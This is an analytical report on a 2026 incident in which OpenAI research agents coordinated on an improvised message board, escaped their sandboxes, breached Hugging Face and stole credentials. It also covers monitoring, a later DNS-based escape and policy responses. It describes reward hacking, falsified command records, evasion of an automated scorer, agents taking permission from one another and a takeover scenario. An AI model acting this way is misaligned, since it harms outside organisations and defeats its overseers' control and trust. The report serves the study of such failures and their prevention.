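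In August 2026 the Institute assigned that summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, to Level 2, which is debatable. In the case that worried the Institute most, an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test invented online identities to get its malicious code accepted. The Institute identified deception, manipulation and the acquisition of resources without permission. That matches one of the criteria for Level 4, and the fake identities look a lot like strategic concealment. If a case has to meet every criterion, Level 2 is defensible, because the testers found no evidence of harm and such incidents were not widespread. But the definitions don't specify whether one criterion is enough, so two careful analysts could rate the same event two levels apart.

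The Observatory's data raises the same problem. Hundreds of similar incidents with different products seem closer to Level 3 than Level 2, unless most are too trivial to count. A warning level meant to trigger precautions needs a clearer rule. The levels also depend on what people can see, and Ritika Verma, who helped write the framework, now thinks that is its weak point. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), she argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

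Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, score models before anything goes wrong. Criminologists often explain a crime by a combination of motive, ability and weak supervision, and the framework treats AI in much the same way. It covers 13 aspects of behaviour. Five concern misaligned motives, such as power-seeking and flattery, three concern dangerous abilities, and five concern evading monitors. The researchers measure them with 29 sets of tests and combine the results:

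risk score = motive × capability × evasion

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a model that scores low on any one of them gets a low total. With invented scores, a model at 0.6 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion would get 0.048. If it learned to evade monitors and its evasion score rose to 0.5, its total would be 0.24, five times as high, even with the same motive and capability scores. The formula gives a sensible result for the flattering version of GPT-4o. Its flattery counts as a misaligned motive, but it flattered everyone in plain view, so it would score low on evasion and therefore get a low total.

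To test the score, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective and another model, GPT-4.1, didn't catch it. Across 13 models, the risk score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of averages, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting which scenarios they will fail. With only 13 models, the usual statistical formula gives a range of about 0.54 to 0.95 for the true correlation, and even that range assumes the models are independent, though five of them belong to the same Qwen family.

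The simulations were also built from the same parts as the score, since each scenario combined one motive, one ability and one form of evasion from the list of 13. The result shows that tests needing few resources can predict the results of tests needing many, which is useful to a developer with many models to check. It doesn't show that either kind of test predicts failures in real use, because a model that recognises tests could do well in both.

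Nobody has tested either framework against an actual loss of control, because there hasn't been one. But researchers could test them on less severe outcomes by publishing each model's risk score on the day of its release, then comparing it with the number of serious failures per million tasks over the next six months. For the warning levels, they could check whether worse incidents followed a rise more often than chance would predict. Both tests require total task counts, which companies have not published, and passing them would show only that an indicator works for failures that people survived and noticed.

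### Recalling a model

The corrections to Sydney, GPT-4o and Grok all depended on each company controlling the only copy in use. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said after the GPT-4o episode that with an open model, "you can't roll these things back".

For many faults this doesn't matter much. Most people who run a model that gives bad answers will be glad to download a corrected version, and the few who don't will mainly hurt themselves. It matters more if a failure can spread or if some users want the dangerous behaviour. If nine in ten operators replaced a model that could copy itself to other machines, the remaining tenth could keep it spreading.

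Hosting a model centrally doesn't make every failure reversible. Restoring an old version doesn't recover emails that an agent has deleted or withdraw code that it has published. It also doesn't help if someone has stolen the weights or if the earlier version has the same fault. OpenClaw is an intermediate case, because many people run it on their own computers but connect it to a model on a company's servers. No one can recall their copies of OpenClaw, but the company can stop supplying the model if it can tell which customers' agents are misbehaving.

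A developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall them, so it has to find the faults beforehand. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that relying on this is risky, because the model's flattery became obvious only after the full release. If OpenAI had published the weights of that version, anyone who liked it could still be using it.

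## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The weights of the models that broke into Hugging Face stayed on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI never had to recall them. Even so, 68 days passed between the agents' first message to one another and the alert that exposed them. In that time, OpenAI's staff had at least three good opportunities to stop the failure: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

### From the first message to the first repair

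OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It intended most of these agents to work alone, and many had no internet access. But they could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store they shared.

On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an agent needed a file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package store asking for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same password, so they didn't have to break in. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, helped by information from the notes.

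At about that time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The leaders who later dealt with the outage did not know about the board. OpenAI has not explained what the team did with its discovery.

The next opportunity to intervene was better, because staff had noticed the failure, roughly understood it and had the power to end it. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws, gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

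The agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity crashed the store late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, with the known flaw blocked and the shared password removed. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. This was quick and competent as a response to an ordinary break-in. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

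### The attack and its discovery

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store went into service. By that afternoon they also had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them for the other agents. Early on 11 July an agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal information, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on them. Within 13 hours of that, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

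Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner than OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first got in, without knowing whose they were. It published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

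By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems. On 13 July they stole the key that the package store used to approve administrators. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found this key in material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control.

A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of the machine that hosted the package store. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents switched it off. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

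### How long detection took

| Event | Date | Days until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write their first known file to the package store | 20 April | 90 |
| First message to other agents | 12 May | 68 |
| Agents reach the internet through the store; a team notices at about this time | 26 May | 54 |
| First security alert | 27 June | 22 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident after the outage | 5 July | 14 |
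| Agents restore the message board | 8 July | 11 |
| Agents first extract information from Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 8 |

The lag is usually given as 68 days, with 19 July as the day the failure was recognised. But the responders on 27 June arguably recognised the failure and were able to act. If so, the lag was 46 days, and the other 22 days were a failure of judgement. Better alarms would have shortened the 46-day lag but not necessarily the 22 days that followed.

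### Why the agents did it

In its public summary, OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the incident. The first was reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, so training made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main attacking model and found that agents had probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as the run went on.

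Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to use these habits. In each ExploitGym task, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and must use it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board.

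The third pattern was unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains agents to work in teams using a special tool, and it believes the habit carried over to agents that didn't have the tool. In training, one agent would leave a note, often for its own use, and another would find it and realise that other agents were there. The overall rate of such communication stayed fairly flat during the run that OpenAI studied, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

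Agents also adopted goals from one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not authorise this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part. About 95% of those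 involved ran on the unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked the others for ideas. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. When a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first agent handed over its notes. The new agent became a kind of manager, issuing about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One received approval for such an experiment on the condition that it accepted "permadeath".

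The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check their records and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or obtain the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

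OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The way the agents joined in is more worrying than their motive. At first, only about a fifth of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. After one of them showed that it could read files on the company's servers, the share rose to more than 90% within hours. This resembles Christiano's cascade, in which more systems join an attempt as it looks more likely to succeed, although these agents wanted a pass mark rather than power. It also fits Crawley and Tanaka's warning that agents may behave very differently in a large group. Testing a single agent would not have revealed how hundreds would behave together.

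### What ended the attack on Hugging Face

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not expected so many budgets to run out together.

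The attack had lost most of its force, apparently through luck, but the remaining agents kept collecting credentials throughout 12 July and copied source code early the next morning. The attack ended because Hugging Face locked the agents out, while OpenAI still didn't know it was happening.

### Where correction broke down

People had plenty of time to respond to this failure while it was still small. The early notes did no damage, and a similar but smaller incident came before the July attack. On 26 May, in an unrelated run, agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a relay on the company's site that let them reach the rest of the internet. Anyone who investigated this would have learned that agents would use stolen credentials on Hugging Face.

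People also noticed, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. One team knew about the message board in late May and the on-call responders knew in June. The leaders handling the outage in July did not, so the company started its third investigation almost from the beginning.

The July repair failed mainly because it did not address the root cause. The responders found and closed the flaw that had allowed the package store to be taken over, but they do not seem to have asked why agents were trying to take control of it, which is the kind of omission Barrett and colleagues warn about. The impossible tasks were still in the test, and the agents still shared a service that could reach the internet and had other flaws.

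Rebuilding the store also couldn't change what the model had learned. OpenAI notes that the agents that restored the board ran on a model trained while the first board and the route to the internet were available, so the habit was probably already in the model's weights. Similarly, in the experiments on conditional misalignment, a fault could seem to be gone and then return when the model was used in contexts resembling its training.

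OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but on 27 June its staff saw no need to. Stopping everything also took longer than one might expect, given that the company controls its own servers. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. It has since changed its training, containment and monitoring, but the July repair also seemed sound until agents tested it.

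### Whether monitoring would have prevented it

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face on 11 July. If this is right, the warning would have come by the early morning of 10 July, more than nine days before the actual alert on 19 July.

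That would have been early enough to protect Hugging Face if responders had acted as they did on 19 July, when they began stopping runs within six hours. It might not have protected everyone, because on the morning of 9 July, 44 hours before the breach, agents had already taken over a workspace that someone else was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in hiding their reasoning. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and it is easier to catch an incident one has already studied than a new one. An alert also helps only if people act on it, which they didn't in June. OpenAI now expects responders to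 pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, and this rule may matter as much as the monitors.

OpenAI also found in later tests that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its public products. That is a large improvement, but it measures how often agents start to misbehave, and most of the attackers in July joined in after others had started.

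### How far to trust the evidence

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of their data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI is therefore the main source for what happened in May, how training shaped the model and what the agents did inside the company after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

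The three investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

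The agents had also altered some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. More skilful alterations would have been harder to spot. Cotra (2026) recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the team discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their records on the second-to-last day of its visit. The team had originally planned to stay for two days, and would probably have missed these efforts if it had.

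The counts of agents and messages are the most certain findings, because they come directly from the message board and the investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote them. The findings about motives are less certain, because they depend on one model's interpretation of what other models wrote.

### Halfway to a takeover, or a lapse in containment

Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the reward hacking known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make its program pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them, and tried to cover their tracks.

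Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden group inside an AI company and try hard to keep it running. She expected agents to be capable of this within about six months, by roughly the end of February 2027, but that estimate does not cover what could follow. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled AI development there. If governments and armies had come to depend on these systems, the group might be able to seize power.

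Cotra's 50% is her impression of how much of the distance has been covered, not a probability, and nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. The events of 19 July give her view some support, because agents running on one model used what agents running on another had left behind. But the agents made little effort to hide from people, as Cotra accepts, and people stopped them after deciding to. She worries that the agents could easily have tried harder to hide, and that a future group might not leave such a clear warning.

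Other experts saw a more ordinary failure. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants. She called sandboxes "notoriously insecure" and said this one was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a software download service. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, blamed people for designing a test that rewarded success, relaxing the controls and underestimating the models. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent hadn't really run amok.

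Khlaaf is right about the containment. A physically isolated network would have protected Hugging Face, and agents with separate package stores could not have used a shared one as a message board. But poor containment explains only why the agents were able to do this. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task before they joined in. The tendency to overstep limits was not unique to this test. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface could not set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed it.

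Buckley's account also needs correcting, because the agents were pursuing a pass mark rather than the task OpenAI gave them, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. None of this shows malice, so if running amok means acting with malice, Woodward is right too.

The security researcher Marcus Hutchins was more cynical, telling Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's July announcement was publicity first and an apology second. That may be a fair description of the announcement, but the technical report that followed in August revealed the decision of 27 June, which reflects badly on the company.

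The incident is at most a partial counterexample to Kokotajlo's prediction that no AI would gain power over its developer and then do more damage before people caught it. The agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, which may be more than he expected. But they did not control the company's data centres or win anyone's trust, and they were trying to beat a test rather than the company.

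An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that similar incidents had been happening at the company for some time. "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them," the employee said, adding that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. The employee's account supports Khlaaf's view that OpenAI should have built a stronger barrier long before July. It is also consistent with Christiano's fear that developers would keep fixing individual failures without removing the tendency that caused them.

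## How companies and governments responded to the 2026 incident

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. OpenAI had good reason to act because its own agents had escaped and it could change how it trained and tested them. Rival companies and governments could more easily treat the incident as someone else's problem.

### When a warning shot changes policy

Researchers who want to halt superintelligence development have listed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to an effective response. The event has to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It has to make a strong impression, arrive suddenly and surprise people. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, since they might instead conclude that they need more AI. Someone also has to have a workable policy ready.

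Quite possibly, no event will meet all eight. A pandemic created with AI's help would be terrifying, but investigators might never prove that AI played a part. They still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Governments would also want AI to help find treatments.

Cyberattacks are often easier to attribute, but people don't always notice them. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company suspended operations, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours, but drew little attention outside the security profession. Public attention seems to depend more on disruption to daily life than on how dangerous the attackers' methods were.

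In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people will respond badly even to a large shock. Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have ended experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted. They also cite a drastic response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The example supports their advice to prepare a policy in advance, but it also shows that a prepared policy may not address the cause.

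One campaigner for a pause in AI development argues that people should not wait for a warning shot. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines, decides that its patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kills several thousand of them. Hospitals would report the deaths separately and blame power cuts or a faulty software update. Lawyers would look for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another one or lost interest. She argues that people will recognise a warning only if someone has already explained the danger to them, so campaigners have to do the same work whether or not a disaster is coming.

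A reader of her argument replied that accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study them in detail as investigators study plane crashes. This can happen without a frightened public, but only if the developer is willing to investigate and can find the cause.

The July incident met some of the eight conditions. It came early, it surprised at least one of the experts who investigated it, and its cause was clear because OpenAI said AI was responsible. But it disrupted computer systems rather than daily life, and no government had a policy ready. The response was roughly what one would therefore expect, stronger among people inside the industry than among the public or lawmakers.

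### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each job before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

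The July agents had used a shared package store to exchange messages and to reach the internet. In response, OpenAI began removing shared services that might be vulnerable. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI had previously monitored mainly the work it considered riskiest, leaving out some training and testing that involved tools. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Its staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a serious violation could continue for about an hour even if everything goes to plan.

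This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers. A company under pressure to save money would have a reason to monitor less.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises another doubt, citing research, including some by Anthropic, that found a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real goals. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie in their chain of thought. The detectors should help because a model can't evade them simply by leaving something out of its written reasoning, but they may miss kinds of misbehaviour they haven't been trained to recognise.

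OpenAI also changed its training. It improved the scoring to discourage unsafe behaviour, trained models to be more honest about what they had done, and tried to reduce how often they exploited weak graders. These measures come closer to the root causes than better sandboxes do, because the July agents had learned in training that getting round a restriction could earn a high score.

OpenAI kept developing AI, however. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. With the right tools, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned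 to release Astra, with stronger safeguards.

### The September escape

The new safeguards failed in one respect within five weeks. On 20 September, a research model was trying to answer a question in a training environment with restricted internet access. It used its built-in search tool, then tried to reach search engines directly but was blocked. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used that gap to query an outside chatbot.

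TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

The detection lag had therefore fallen from 68 days to less than 20 minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the September escape took place where OpenAI was already monitoring. The time needed to stop the activity improved much less. On 19 July responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert. The two and a half hours taken in September was shorter, but still five times the 30 minutes OpenAI's own rule allowed.

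OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. This was probably the clearest case of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

METR reported in October that its review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, as it stood in July, had found several gaps. On 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was training its leading models without an internet connection. A monitor automatically stops training if a model gets online anyway, and the company can halt a research model's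 output within 35 seconds of an order.

That would have ended the September escape sooner if it had worked at the time, but it would not have helped on 27 June, when staff knew what the agents were doing and chose not to give the order.

### Whether the same failures returned

OpenAI disclosed several other incidents in September. Its agents had used developer keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. An internal model had published a researcher's GitHub access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Transluce, an AI research group, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of an effect on its site.

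Some incidents disclosed in September may have happened months earlier, so they should not all be counted as failures of the August repairs. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but Australian authorities did not learn of it until September, nearly three months later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Because of the delay, the people who ran the portal could not investigate while the evidence was fresh, and other governments had no reason to check their own sites.

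The 20 September escape came after the August repairs and resembled the July incident. In both, an agent met an obstacle, found a technical way round it and ignored the restriction. The model escaped in September even though OpenAI had already been penalising such escapes in its training. The penalties had therefore not removed the tendency, though they may have made attempts less frequent.

OpenAI's repair went further than its July rebuild of the package store, which had left the habit in the model's weights for later training to suppress. This time it blocked the route at two independent layers, abandoned the training run, and planned a new one with more alignment work. Starting again is expensive, but it avoids carrying the habit over into the new model.

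Better containment will also make agents' remaining tendency to escape harder to assess. If an agent cannot reach the internet, the absence of escapes shows that the barrier works, but little about whether the agent would leave if it could. OpenAI could partly solve this problem by reporting how often agents try to get out. A steady rate of blocked attempts would suggest that it had improved containment without addressing why agents try to escape. A falling rate would suggest that the tendency had weakened, unless the models had only become better at recognising which attempts would get caught.

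OpenAI did disclose one danger before any known harm had come from it. On 25 September the company described self-replicating prompt injections, messages that hijack an AI agent and make it pass the same message on to other agents, much like a computer worm. OpenAI had produced them in simulations by having models attack one another, and saw no effect outside those simulations.

### Anthropic changes its position

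Anthropic initially said it did not need to slow down. According to Axios, it argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But there had also been escapes at Anthropic.

Anthropic had reviewed its test runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed until Anthropic told them. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused training it considered non-essential.

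In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that efforts to prevent the risks needed time to catch up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving from teams that build more capable models to alignment and other safety projects.

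*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it started pretraining. If that is right, the delay is better evidence of caution than a pause forced by an accident would have been, and not everything that followed the July incident was a response to it.

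Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The aim is to slow the loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next.

These responses may delay dangerous AI only slightly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, where he works, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during those weeks, so the company still makes most of the progress it would have made without the delay.

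The waiting periods have a larger effect, because a company would have to wait each time it finished a better model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how long these periods would delay superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
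| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The first two rows are Lifland's estimates and the third is Gould and Bostock's. All three rows rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures assume that a company applies the wait consistently as progress speeds up, but Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment.

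Olle Häggström has compared AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he thinks the driver should stop. He first took Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

The measures could help even if they barely delay dangerous capabilities. Six weeks spent securing a model's weights, for example, could prevent a theft. But Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of the measures in the table would provide that much time. Gan calculated that about 17 months would be needed if a company put all its computing power into safety research.

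### What has become binding

The incident-reporting laws that applied to American developers in 2026 predated the incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

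SB 53's definition of an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and the model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

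It is unclear whether the July attack would qualify. It injured nobody. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, but they did so to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether this subverted OpenAI's controls and raised the risk of catastrophe. Whether an incident that OpenAI itself calls a warning shot qualifies should probably not depend on such an argument.

These deadlines also start when a developer discovers or identifies an incident, so they would not have shortened the 68 days before OpenAI understood what was happening. The reports go to state officials, so a foreign government whose website an agent had entered could still find out last. It would be useful to require developers to tell the victim as well.

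OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, and includes a section on reporting incidents. OpenAI therefore already had a legal process for incidents while its agents were using the first message board, but the process could help only after people recognised the incident.

The US federal government has investigated and negotiated more than it has legislated. The Senate opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In August, the news site Forkast reported that a Kill Switch Act was before Congress, but a pending bill has no legal force. OpenAI has said it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

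In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new leading model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. The law would impose a waiting period between generations of AI. The government could also block a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

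Unlike many release rules, such a law would cover the stage at which the July agents escaped. Evaluators inside OpenAI might also have asked more questions when a team found the first message board in May. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry.

Congress might use a federal law to prevent states from passing stricter ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal rules should mostly be a minimum, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz adds that liability is not enough on its own, because courts can award damages after an accident but not after a catastrophe that nobody survives.

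The United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September 2026. It could help if an agent escaped in one country and attacked systems in the other, and the attack looked like a deliberate act by the first country's government. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

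| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Kill Switch Act | Nobody yet | Before Congress in August |
| US–China incident hotline | The two governments | Announced in September |
| OpenAI's monitoring and pause rules | OpenAI | Company policy, which it can change |
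| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment |

### What competition prevented

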